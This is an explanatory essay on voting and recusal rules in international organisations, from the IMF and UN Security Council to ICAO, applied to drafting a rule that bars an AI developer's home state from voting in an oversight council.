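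Drafters also need a basis for the weights. Development banks can use each member's financial contribution, and commodity organisations can use exports and imports, but an oversight body has no equally natural measure. Weights based on the size of a member's industry would give more votes to states with more companies to defend. Forethought tentatively considers weighted voting feasible among Western allies, but acknowledges this could be wrong if states accept it only in lending institutions, or only where members make large financial contributions.

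A *double majority* limits the effect of weights by requiring a decision to pass two tests, usually a share of the members and a share of the weighted votes. The European Union's qualified majority, for example, has separate tests for states and population. Suppose a decision of the council of 25 needs the support of more than half of the members, and those supporters must together have more than half of the industry. The home state has 40% of the industry, its allies 12%, the 13 supporters 36% and the abstainers 12%. The supporters are a majority of the members, but the decision fails because they have only 36% of the industry. If the home state is excluded from both counts, the supporters have 36 of the remaining 60 points, or 60%, and the decision passes.

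Some organisations divide their members into chambers of states with similar interests. In the council of the International Seabed Authority, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block it. In a chamber of four, three states can do this. If such a chamber consists of the states whose companies the body supervises, they gain a collective veto that is not apparent from the overall threshold.

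Under the first agreements of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% of the total, according to Forethought. The United States therefore needed some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without European votes. This gave the Europeans time to negotiate but did not let them delay a decision indefinitely.

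### The 85% rule at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has the best-known weighted system, in which the United States holds a veto by a margin of about one and a half percentage points. Each member commits money, called its quota, and gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in that quota. Members also share equally in the "basic votes", which according to the IMF make up 5.502% of the total. The basic votes shift a little influence towards small members. In August 2026 the United States had 17.42% of quotas but 16.49% of votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*.

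According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, the Fund's loans need only a simple majority, while major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes. The American veto therefore does not cover loans. The United States is in a similar position at the World Bank's main lending arm, where amendments also need 85%. Its share there was 16.05% on 1 April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page.

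Amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need a double majority: three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the voting power. The three-fifths requirement gives small members some protection, because a little over two-fifths of the membership can block an amendment however few votes they hold. An amendment to reform the Fund's Executive Board easily met both requirements. By January 2016, 149 of 189 members, holding 94.04% of the votes, had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

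The Fund's latest attempt to raise its quotas shows how the veto works. In December 2023, governors with nearly 93% of the votes approved a 50% increase, as Reuters' *IMF governors approve 50% increase in lending resources with no shareholding changes* reported. But the increase could not take effect until members with 85% of quotas had also consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not consented, and without it the total could reach at most about 82.6%.

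Other large members are far from having this power. By the IMF's figures, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together held 14.82% of quotas, so even if all five had refused, they would have fallen just short of blocking the increase.

Two successive Treasury secretaries had supported the increase but Congress had not approved it, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026. Some Republicans thought it favoured China, because it came with a promise to revise the distribution of quotas later. The Fund's board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast. It did so repeatedly, and in May 2026 moved the deadline to 15 November, according to the IMF. IANS reported in *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* that the Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress in mid-October. The Fund's previous quota reform had waited more than five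 years for Congress, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*.

Because the 85% is a share of all quotas, a member that does nothing counts against the increase. The requirement therefore let the US Congress block the increase without holding a vote. An oversight body could have the same problem if its decisions needed written consent from its members' parliaments. A home state's government might accept a measure against one of its companies but be unable to deliver the state's consent.

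A veto may also give a member influence over matters on which it never uses the veto. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reported in October 2026 that the Fund had scaled back its work on climate and gender after American criticism. It's hard to know how much of this was due to the voting rules. The United States is also the Fund's largest contributor and had by then left 66 other international bodies, so the Fund also had reason to worry about losing American money or membership.

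### What comparisons of organisations have found

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, surveyed the main voting systems and found all of them controversial and unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. Their explanation of why rules differ closely follows Buchanan and Tullock. They predict that organisations whose members have similar interests will choose lower thresholds, because a member loses little when like-minded states outvote it.

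Posner and Sykes themselves suggest *quadratic voting*, which lets members show how much they care about a decision by buying extra votes. The price rises with the square of the number bought, so one vote costs one unit, two cost four and three cost nine. In the council of 25, the home state could force a tie under a simple majority by buying seven votes for 49 units, provided nobody else bought more. This is nearly the opposite of recusal, because it treats the home state's large stake as a reason to give it more say. Posner and Sykes accept that the system may be too unusual to be adopted soon.

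*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers the voting rules that governments chose for 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 44% began with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 18% with weighted votes. Blake and Payton estimated that being a security organisation raised the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. They also estimated that being a bank or fund raised the probability of weighted votes by 76 points, and that having a major power among the founders raised it by 8.

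Bodies with more founding members were also much less likely to require unanimity. The predicted probability of unanimity was around 50% with about five founding members, around 25% with 15, and close to zero above 40, where majority voting was more than 90% likely. Governments seem to recognise that vetoes become unworkable in a large group, as Buchanan and Tullock's account would suggest.

These findings support three different voting rules for an oversight body that deals with a security risk, has many members and depends on a few powerful home states. The security risk favours unanimity, the large membership favours majority voting, and the need to keep the powerful states in the body favours weighted votes.

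The data also have limits as a guide for choosing a threshold. For each organisation, Blake and Payton recorded only the rule that its highest body used for ordinary business when the organisation was founded. That leaves out the separate rules of executive councils, which often make the decisions about particular companies. Their majority category combines simple majorities with two-thirds and higher thresholds. They could not find the rules of about a fifth of the organisations they looked for, and those organisations were less likely to have a major power among their founders.

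Political scientists have tested whether majority voting leads to more decisions, using the yearly output of the main decision-making body in each of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. They compared each body with its own past, because the European Union adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. They also scored each organisation on how far its rules had replaced national vetoes with majority voting, and those with higher scores increased their output more in the long run. When the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the European Union, for example, the statistical model predicted a rise of 0.05 on an index of long-run output, and the actual rise was 0.04, or about 120 decisions.

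The result supports the view that vetoes slow an organisation down, but it's not very robust. The effect was not statistically significant without controls for events that affected all organisations in the same year. Organisations that had relied on consensus also tended to make fewer decisions immediately after they extended majority voting. And a count of decisions gives a routine resolution the same weight as a finding against a member's company, which is the kind of decision a home state would fight hardest to prevent.

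Forethought also cites a survey of people who work at international organisations, in which respondents tended to give organisations that decide by consensus lower ratings for solving problems. These ratings are perceptions, and staff may have their own reasons to dislike a rule that lets any government stop their work.

Majority voting may also change what governments demand when they join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where they need unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weaker states that expect to be outvoted.

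None of this research can easily capture the bargaining that takes place before a vote, or instead of one. At the IMF, a "consensus" on the Executive Board usually means that the directors in favour have enough votes to win. At the Inter-American Development Bank, loan proposals have been taken off the agenda because they would have lost. Both cases suggest that members count the likely votes before deciding whether to hold a vote. In the council of 25 with a two-thirds rule for votes cast, a home state that can vote wins by a single vote and has to keep all five abstainers from voting with the accusers. If the treaty bars it from voting, it loses unless it persuades one of the abstainers to vote no. Either way, it has more to gain from negotiating with the five abstainers than with the 13 accusers.

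## Barring an interested state from voting: what has happened in practice

In practice, before a state can be left out of the count, someone has to decide that the rule barring it from voting applies, often over that state's objections. The examples so far are based on the assumption that the barred state is left out.

Rules that bar an interested state from voting rest on an old legal principle that no one should judge their own case. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, should not hear a lawsuit against it. The principle is harder to apply to governments, because delegates to an international council represent their countries and nobody expects them to be neutral.

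### The Mosul dispute of 1925

The first large test between states was over Mosul, an oil-rich province that Turkey and British-ruled Iraq both claimed after the First World War. In the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, Britain and Turkey agreed to refer the border to the Council of the League of Nations if they could not settle it themselves. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, required the Council to decide unanimously. Britain was a permanent member of the Council and Turkey had a seat for this dispute, so if their votes counted, either could block any border it disliked.

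In September 1925 the Council referred the problem to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Spectator (1925) listed the questions: whether the Council could make a binding award, whether the award had to be unanimous, and whether Britain and Turkey had a right to vote. The Court replied on 21 November that the decision would bind both states and had to be unanimous. The British and Turkish representatives could vote, but the Council would ignore their votes when it checked for unanimity.

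The Court relied partly on Article 15 of the Covenant, under which a Council report on a dispute could take effect without the parties' agreement. It also invoked the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit", which Valentin Jeutner quotes and criticises in *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019).

The Council adopted the opinion on 8 December. Leo Amery, the British representative, did not vote. The Spectator reported that Munir Bey, the Turkish representative, voted, but the Council did not count his vote. So the Council applied the Court's rule in the vote on whether to accept it. If the Council had counted Turkey's vote and required unanimity, Turkey could have kept its veto by blocking the opinion. A week later the Council gave nearly all of the province to Iraq. Turkey accepted the border in a 1926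 treaty, in return for a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

Jeutner argues that the principle protects the impartiality of judges and has no place in a political body. If it applied to politics, he says, no state affected by a measure could ever vote on it. The Court had found it "hardly conceivable" that the League Council could decide questions of world peace against the will of the members that would bear most of the consequences. Peters (2023), in *The war in Ukraine and legal limitations on Russian vetoes*, thinks instead that the principle should also govern a body like the UN Security Council, which acts for the whole world and has something like police powers.

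Jeutner's objection is convincing for general policy, where nearly every member has a stake. It is weaker when two states have asked a council to decide one question between them, because the council is then acting much like a court. But Turkey had reason to feel cheated. During the treaty negotiations, the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, had assured the Turkish delegation that the Council could not decide without Turkey's consent. The Spectator called this "an unfortunate slip". A state that learns only after a dispute has begun that its vote will not count is likely to see even a good rule as a trick.

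Turkey stopped taking part in the Council's proceedings on Mosul and did not join the League until 1932. The League did not make the Court's approach its general practice. In October 1931, thirteen Council members voted to call on Japan to withdraw its troops in Manchuria by a fixed date. Only Japan voted against the resolution, and it failed.

### The duty to abstain in the UN Charter

When governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, the United States and Britain wanted a party to a dispute to lose its vote. The Soviet Union wanted to preserve the veto, without which the major powers would not have joined. The compromise, Article 27(3), requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on some Security Council decisions.

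A Security Council member must abstain only if four conditions hold, according to *In Hindsight*, an article from the research organisation Security Council Report. The decision must be substantive rather than procedural. It must fall under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. There must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it.

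The condition about Chapter VI limits the rule most. Under that chapter, the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend a solution. A permanent member must therefore abstain when the Council decides whether to investigate it, but it can veto sanctions or military force against itself because those come under Chapter VII.

The duty to abstain also matters much more for the five permanent members than for the elected ones. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes (before 1966, seven of 11), and recusal does not lower that number, so an elected member's abstention has the same effect on the count as a no vote. A permanent member that abstains, however, gives up its veto. According to *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020), governments accepted from the outset that such an abstention would not defeat a resolution.

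The table gives the main cases.

| Year | Matter before the Council | Interested member | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | French and British troops in Syria and Lebanon | France, United Kingdom | Abstained, without accepting that they had to |
| 1947 | Damage to British warships in the Corfu Channel, off Albania | United Kingdom | Voted to set up an inquiry, then abstained twice |
| 1947 | Egypt's complaint about British troops | United Kingdom | Abstained 11 times |
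| 1950 | Palestine | Egypt | Abstained, citing Article 27(3) |
| 1950–1953 | Kashmir | India, then Pakistan | Abstained six times and once |
| 1951 | Egypt's restrictions on shipping in the Suez Canal | Five members that had complained to Egypt | Voted |
| 1960 | Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentina | Argentina | Did not vote, citing Article 27(3) |
| 1976 | France's referendum on the island of Mayotte | France | Vetoed |
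| 1980 | Zimbabwe's transition to independence | United Kingdom | Did not vote, without citing the rule |
| 2014 | Russia's referendum in Crimea | Russia | Vetoed |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine and referendums there | Russia | Vetoed two resolutions |
| 2025 | Ending the war in Ukraine | Russia | Vetoed two amendments |

Sources count these cases differently. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by the United Kingdom and one by Egypt. The earlier article counts individual votes, so it records 11 British abstentions on a single complaint. The legal scholar Enrico Milano found 16 cases between 1952 and 1990 in which a member failed to observe the rule.

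### What the early abstentions achieved

The first disputes raised most of the problems that later made the rule useless. In February 1946 the Council debated the British troops in Greece, and the Netherlands asked whether the parties could vote. The Council's president said the duty to abstain would apply once the Council had declared the matter a dispute, which it never did. According to *Article 27*, an official United Nations record of the Council's practice, the Council let every member vote on one proposal and settled for a statement by the president after the Soviet Union threatened to veto another.

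Later that month, Syria and Lebanon complained about French and British troops on their territory. Some members wanted to establish that whether a dispute existed was a procedural question, to which the veto does not apply. They warned that a permanent member could otherwise escape the duty to abstain by vetoing the finding that there was a dispute. The Council decided not to vote on the point. France and Britain offered to abstain "without prejudice to the question whether a dispute exists", and the Council accepted.

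Despite their abstentions, the resolution failed because the Soviet Union found the text too mild and vetoed it. In March 1947, Britain abstained as the accuser in the dispute over mines that had damaged its warships in the Corfu Channel, and the Soviet Union vetoed the text on behalf of its ally Albania. As under consensus minus one, removing the interested state's veto left the other vetoes in place. In the dispute over British troops in Egypt, Britain did not need a veto because none of the three proposals won the seven votes required.

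So none of these abstentions allowed a decision that the abstaining permanent member wanted to block. Argentina also gave up little by not voting in 1960, because it had brought the complaint and the resolution passed without its vote. India and Pakistan followed the rule most consistently. Neither had a veto to lose, and each had an interest in the other abstaining too.

In 1951 Israel complained to the Security Council about Egypt's restrictions on shipping through the Suez Canal. Egypt argued that France, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States should abstain because they had sent it similar complaints. Excluding them would have left six of the Council's 11 members, too few to pass a resolution, which needed seven votes. The five replied that only the complaining state and the accused state were parties to the dispute, and that a wider definition would paralyse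 the Council. Egypt proposed referring the question to the ICJ, but no Council member sponsored the request, and all five voted for the resolution.

Both sides had a point. A state that has made the same complaint is hardly impartial, but a broad definition of interest can leave a council with too few voters to decide anything. Drafters can prevent this by basing the voting threshold on the number of members still eligible to vote, which the Charter does not do.

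### Russia's votes on Ukraine

On 15 March 2014 the Council voted on a resolution declaring that a referendum planned for the next day in Crimea, which Russia was annexing from Ukraine, could have no validity. The text urged the parties to seek a "peaceful resolution of this dispute", which is the language of Chapter VI. It would be hard to find a clearer case for applying the abstention rule, but Russia vetoed the resolution. According to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017), no Council member said that Russia had to abstain.

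Russia vetoed two more resolutions in 2022. The first, on 25 February, deplored its invasion of Ukraine, and the second, on 30 September, condemned the referendums it had organised in occupied regions. After the February vote, Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". The three texts had 13, 11 and 10 votes in favour, so all would have passed if Russia had abstained or the Council had disregarded its vote.

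On 24 February 2025 Russia vetoed two European amendments to an American resolution calling for a swift end to the war. One reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and the other called for a just and lasting peace. Russia then voted for the resolution itself, which passed with ten votes. Without Russia's vote, it would still have had the nine it needed.

Russia would have had to abstain only if these resolutions fell under Chapter VI, and resolutions under that chapter can only make recommendations. Its recusal would have let the Council state a position on the invasion but would not have stopped the war, and Russia could still have vetoed sanctions.

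### Why the rule lapsed

The Charter does not define "dispute" or "party to a dispute". A government that wants to vote can argue that the matter is a "situation", a broader term also in the Charter, or that the resolution does not fall under Chapter VI. The second argument is easier to make because the Council often leaves unclear which chapter it is acting under, sometimes on purpose so that members can agree on a text.

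No outside body is responsible for deciding these questions before the Council votes. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ said that the Council itself must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties. A permanent member can try to veto that determination. It can also claim that its veto covers the earlier question of whether the determination is procedural, a tactic known as the *double veto*. These possibilities justify the concern that some members raised in 1946.

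There may be a way around the double veto. In September 1950 the Council voted on whether to invite the People's Republic of China to a debate on Taiwan. The Republic of China, which then held the permanent seat, tried to veto the finding that this was a procedural matter. The president ruled that the attempt had no effect, and the ruling stood because the members did not vote to overturn it. A president could in principle make a similar ruling that a party's vote does not count, much as the League Council ignored Munir Bey's vote. But a permanent member would fight much harder over its veto on a resolution about its own war than over an invitation to a meeting.

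The other permanent members are unlikely to support such a ruling, since it would set a precedent for their own disputes. Security Council Report suggests that this explains their silence over Crimea in 2014. France was unusually open in 1976, when it vetoed a resolution on Mayotte, an island that the Comoros also claimed. When several elected members challenged France, its delegate answered that the Council had long allowed states to vote on matters that concerned them. The president then pointed out that any challenge to a member's right to vote has to come before the vote.

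Elected members could raise a challenge in time, but they rarely do. Some may not have known the rule well in 2014, and others may have been reluctant to confront a permanent member without support, because they serve only two years and need the permanent members' cooperation on other business. Each vote that passes without a challenge also makes the next challenge look more like an attempt to single out one state.

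The lapse of the rule affects arms control too. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a member that suspects another of breaking it can complain only to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons, and proposed a commission of inquiry. An inquiry normally falls under Chapter VI, so Russia and the United States probably both had a duty to abstain, but both voted. Their votes did not change the outcome, because only Russia and China supported the inquiry and most other members found the evidence weak or took no side. But even if the evidence had been good and the inquiry had won nine votes, the United States could have vetoed an investigation of itself, as any other permanent member could if it were accused.

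### Attempts to revive the duty to abstain

Security Council Report wrote soon after the Crimea vote that obligatory abstentions seemed to have "vanished under a tacit agreement". Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, disagrees. A rule can lapse through disuse only if states accept that it has lapsed, and he finds no such agreement, because governments have kept objecting to violations. In his view, parties to a dispute still have a legal duty to abstain. He also suggests that the text of the draft resolution can identify the parties. If a draft refers to a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, for example, the Council would not need a separate finding on who the parties are.

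This would be quicker than a preliminary vote, but it would let the sponsors of a resolution disqualify an opponent by naming it in the text. The Council would need a way to reject abusive drafts, and would again have to settle who decides.

Peters goes further than Kato, arguing that when a permanent member uses its veto to shield its own obvious aggression, the other members should treat the vote as an abstention. She bases this on the duty to exercise treaty rights in good faith as well as on Article 27(3), and suggests that the General Assembly or the ICJ could decide when a veto is abusive. She limits the argument to resolutions under Chapter VI and acknowledges that states have not acted on it. *Das Veto in eigener Sache*, a German article, also argues for a duty to abstain but describes the legal consequences of violating it as unclear. It recommends that the Assembly ask for an advisory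 opinion.

Governments have become more vocal about Article 27(3) since 2022. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, calls for full adherence to the Charter and specifically mentions the article. In a Council debate on working methods on 14 November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council, including Switzerland on behalf of a group of 27 states, demanded that members follow the rule. No Council member joined them at that meeting.

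*Living with the Veto* discusses several options. The Council could adopt a statement defining the terms, though the permanent members have little reason to agree to one. The Assembly could define them in a resolution, which would carry political weight but would not bind the Council, or it could refer the question to the ICJ. Sponsors could cite Chapter VI in their drafts, which would remove one excuse for voting. Governments could also sign a joint promise to abstain in their own disputes, though it would be easiest to get from states without a veto, whose abstentions matter least.

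By March 2026, when the study appeared, none of these proposals had changed how the permanent members vote. The rule depends on cooperation from the members it is meant to restrain, which is a bigger problem than any shortage of legal arguments.

### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

The European Union has a clearer exclusion rule, but combines it with a threshold that makes it ineffective. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the members act against a government that breaches the Union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The process has three steps:

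| Step | Votes needed, without the accused state |
|---|---|
| Finding a clear risk of a serious breach | Four-fifths of the other members (21 of 26) |
| Finding a serious and persistent breach | No vote against among the other 26 leaders |
| Suspending rights, including voting rights | 72% of the other members (19 of 26), with 65% of their population |

The proposal names the state concerned, so nobody has to argue about who the interested party is. Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union then excludes that state from both the vote and the count. At the second step, a single ally can still block the decision, but it must openly vote no, because abstentions do not prevent a decision.

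The European Commission started the EU's Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, mainly over the independence of its courts, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government would be excluded from voting in its own case but could block a finding against the other, and the two promised to protect each other. Some legal scholars proposed excluding both from both cases, arguing that each had a stake in the other's acquittal. This is hard to justify from the text of the treaty, which excludes only "the Member State in question".

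The unanimity requirement explains only part of the deadlock. Blocking a decision at the first step takes six votes, and Poland and Hungary each had only one in the other's case. Yet the other governments held hearings for years without calling a vote. They may have seen little use in a formal warning when everyone knew the next step would fail. Many governments also dislike judging another member's domestic affairs, partly because their own could be judged next.

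Poland elected a new government in October 2023, and the Commission ended the Polish procedure in May 2024 after the government presented plans to restore judicial independence. Hungary had by then lost Poland's protection, but Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had said in January 2024 that he would not agree to punish Hungary. By mid-2025 there had still been no vote on even the first step of the Hungarian procedure.

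In December 2022, EU members suspended about €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary under a regulation that protects the EU budget. The decision needed only an ordinary qualified majority, and Hungary kept its vote. This rule achieved more than the one that excluded the accused state but required all other members to agree. The comparison isn't perfect, since governments may find it easier to withhold money than to take away voting rights, but it is consistent with the calculation for the council of 25, where recusal could not overcome a consensus rule.

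### The ICAO Council and flight MH17

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has a recusal rule that causes very little argument. Article 84 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, allows a state to bring a dispute about the treaty to ICAO's 36-member Council. No Council member may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. Decisions need a majority of the Council's members, and no member has a veto.

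The parties are easy to identify because one state files an application against another, as in a lawsuit. In 2017 Qatar brought a case against Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had closed their airspace to its aircraft. Three of the four, all but Bahrain, had seats on the Council. In June 2018 the Council rejected the four states' objections to its jurisdiction by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Those figures add up to 33, which is the size of the Council without those three states. The four governments appealed to the ICJ and lost, and the parties settled their wider dispute in 2021 before the Council had decided who was right.

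On 12 May 2025, the ICAO Council ruled on the merits of a dispute between states for the first time, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case*. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case against Russia after a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Council found that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reported that a large majority voted for the finding.

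The recusal rule excluded only Australia, one of the accusers, because it was the only one of the three parties on the Council. Russia had lost its seat in the 2022 elections, and the Netherlands did not have one at the time. Because ICAO requires a majority of all Council members, Australia's exclusion had the same effect as a vote against its own case. The majority in favour was large enough that this didn't matter, but in a close vote it could have let Russia escape a finding.

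The rule also left other interested states free to vote if they were not parties to the dispute. Malaysia, whose national airline had lost the plane, and the United Kingdom, which had lost ten citizens, were both on the Council and could vote. This is the narrow definition that the five members defended in the Suez case. It lets some biased states vote, but everyone knows in advance who may vote, and the Council keeps enough members to reach a decision.

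ICAO's members can also keep a state from judging its own conduct by not electing it to the Council. Russia tried to regain its seat in September 2025 but fell six votes short, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025). Ukraine welcomed the result, saying that a country that violates the convention cannot help govern aviation. Losing an election excludes a state much more broadly than recusal does, because the state loses its vote on everything the Council does for three years. Members cannot exclude the Security Council's permanent members this way, because the UN Charter names them.

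Australia, the Netherlands and Russia had no vote on the ICAO Council's ruling. After it, Australia and the Netherlands asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations. Russia has appealed the ruling to the International Court of Justice, as the Chicago Convention allows.

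## How to write a recusal rule for a company's home state

ICAO's recusal rule is easy to apply because one government files a case against another. When an oversight body investigates a company, there may be no such case. An inspector reports a suspicion, and the company's home state is formally neither accuser nor accused. Drafters who want that state to step aside have to decide what triggers recusal, which states it covers, who rules if a state objects, what the state gives up, and whether the required majority shrinks without it. If the rule leaves any of these unclear, a government that wants to keep its vote can exploit the gap.

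Suppose the council of 25 has to decide whether an AI developer broke the rules and should stop work at one of its data centres. The developer is registered and headquartered in one country. Its data centres are in a second, most of its investors are in a third and its chip supplier is in a fourth. All four countries sit on the council.

### What triggers recusal

The narrowest trigger for recusal is a formal dispute. Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, reproduced in ICAO's *Settlement of disputes under Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention*, bars a Council member from voting on "any dispute to which it is a party". But the article lets the Council decide any "disagreement" between states. In the ICJ appeal over Qatar's case, Berman (2020), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Berman*, pointed out that not every disagreement amounts to a dispute, and criticised the court for leaving the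 article unclear. A state could argue that it is party only to a disagreement and may therefore vote, much as a Security Council member can call a dispute a "situation". The African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* (2010) makes that argument harder by excluding any member that is party to "a conflict or a situation".

Neither text would help much with the developer. Its home state would keep its vote until another government filed a case, and many governments would rather not accuse a trading partner. An allegation against the company is a better trigger:

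> A member shall not vote on a proposal that concerns a particular company if the member is a home state of that company.

A state could evade the rule by leaving the company's name out of a proposal. A proposal on "all training runs above a stated size" may cover only one developer's project, so the treaty should extend the rule to proposals that affect a single company in practice. A rival could also abuse the rule by making an allegation just to remove the home state's vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has safeguards against similar abuse of challenge inspections. The director-general checks that each request contains the required information, and the Council can consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay some of the costs.

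A financial interest could also trigger recusal, but it is hard to know how far to extend such a rule. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, describes how American lawyers have stretched the rule against judging one's own case. It first covered judges who were parties to a lawsuit, then judges with a financial stake, then judges whose friends or relatives had one. In its widest form, the US federal standard, it covers any judge whose impartiality "might reasonably be questioned".

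That standard would be unworkable for governments, since almost any of them gains or loses something when a large company has to stop work. A government's own shareholding is easier to check. The treaty could treat a member as a home state if its government, or a fund that the government controls, owns at least 5% of the company. Some governments would then hold 4.9%, or divide their shares between two funds. Counting the funds' shares together would stop governments from avoiding the rule by dividing their shares, but not by holding 4.9%.

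### Which states count as interested

Fisheries commissions have long faced this problem with ships. Every ship has a flag state, so a rule based on the flag is simple to apply, but an owner can change the flag, the name and the registered company. CCAMLR's *Combined IUU Vessel Lists Adopted from 2003 to 2009* (2009) includes the Chinese-flagged *North Ocean*, formerly the *Boston*, the *Boston-1* and the *Jian Yuan*. The list names three successive owners, and the second owner's address was care of the first.

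CCAMLR's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing* estimates that illegal catches of toothfish in Antarctic waters in the 1990s were over six times the catch that authorised ships reported. The commission now also looks at the people and companies behind a ship, which a CCAMLR presentation calls "just an asset". Under *Conservation Measure 10-08* (2017), its "control of nationals" rule, members must check whether their citizens, or any people or companies under their jurisdiction, are responsible for, support or benefit from illegal fishing. The measure mentions operators, owners, "effective beneficiaries", insurers and other financial firms. Members must act on what they verify, as far as their own laws allow, and may take away the profits. The flag state remains primarily responsible.

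This is a good precedent for tracing a company's connections but a poor one for deciding who may vote. The measure gives governments duties and works better the more governments it reaches, whereas recusal takes away their votes. If every country with a bank or insurer behind the developer had to step aside, the council might be left with too few members. The five states accused of partiality in the Suez case warned of this problem. So a treaty can use a broad definition for the duty to help an investigation and a narrower one for recusal.

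For the developer, the four countries could be treated like this:

| Country's link to the developer | Its interest in the decision | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or headquarters | Regulates the company, taxes it and may have to answer for its breaches | No vote on any decision about the company |
| Data centres | Loses jobs and revenue if a site closes, and may have to enforce the closure | No vote on decisions about those sites |
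| Investors | Its citizens may lose money, but its government may not | Votes, unless its government or citizens control the company |
| Chip supplier | Loses some sales, though other customers may buy the chips | Votes, after declaring the link |

The hardest decision is whether the rule should cover the country that hosts the data centre. That country could lose more from a closure than the country where the company has its headquarters, but it has little at stake in a decision about, say, the developer's record-keeping. Challenge inspections are a precedent for considering the site as well as the company, because a member can request one at any place under another member's "jurisdiction or control".

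A definition along these lines would be:

> A company's home states are the members where it is registered or has its main management, and any member whose government or nationals control it. For a decision about a facility, the member with jurisdiction over the facility is also a home state.

A company can try to escape this by moving its registration before the vote, perhaps to a country without a seat on the council. To prevent that, the treaty should treat as a home state every state that met the definition at any time between the alleged breach and the decision. Control, which the seabed regime also uses as a test, is harder to establish because a chain of holding companies can hide the real owner. CCAMLR asks its members to exchange information about beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from a ship, and the UK government's *Guidance on CCAMLR Fisheries* includes a declaration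 form for them. An oversight body could require a similar declaration from every company it supervises and use it to keep a register of home states, so that members would know who has to step aside before they learn what a case is about.

### Who rules on a contested recusal

Letting the interested state decide whether to recuse itself is very similar to what American courts do. Each US Supreme Court justice decides whether to step aside, and nobody can review that decision. Lower federal judges also rule on requests to disqualify them, though a higher court can review their rulings. According to Vermeule, two standard defences of this practice are that calling in another judge causes delay and that the first judge knows the case better.

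If a recusal rule doesn't say who decides whether a member must step aside, the decision may stay with that member. Orth (2023) concludes that one American state court has no constitutional authority to disqualify its own justices, even when a justice refers the question to the court. An oversight body would probably have more trouble than a court disqualifying its members, since they are governments rather than judges.

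The chair can quickly decide whether a member must recuse itself, but many councils rotate the position, and the chair may come from the state in question. The 15 members of the African Union's Peace and Security Council, for example, chair it for a month each, in alphabetical order. The other members could decide instead, but a majority could then disqualify an opponent to win the vote that follows. A court would be more neutral but much slower. An appeal could also delay the council's decision on the project. At ICAO, an appeal suspends a Council decision until the court has ruled, according to a working group report (ICAO, 2024). In Qatar's case this took about two years, which would be a long time to leave a dangerous project running.

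The treaty could combine these methods:

> Before debate begins, the chair shall consult the register of home states and announce which members must step aside. The ruling stands unless a majority of the members whose right to vote is not in question overturns it at once. A court may review the ruling later, but the review does not suspend the decision.

If the chair came from a home state, a deputy would have to take over. Governments would probably try to evade the rule by delaying. Russia's two appeals at the Rotterdam meeting each required a secret ballot, and a government could contest each name on the register separately. A single vote on all the challenges would limit the delay. Restricting that vote to members "whose right to vote is not in question" stops two interested states from voting to protect each other, but it also gives their accusers a reason to challenge as many members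 as possible. Challenges should therefore be based only on the register or on new evidence that it is wrong.

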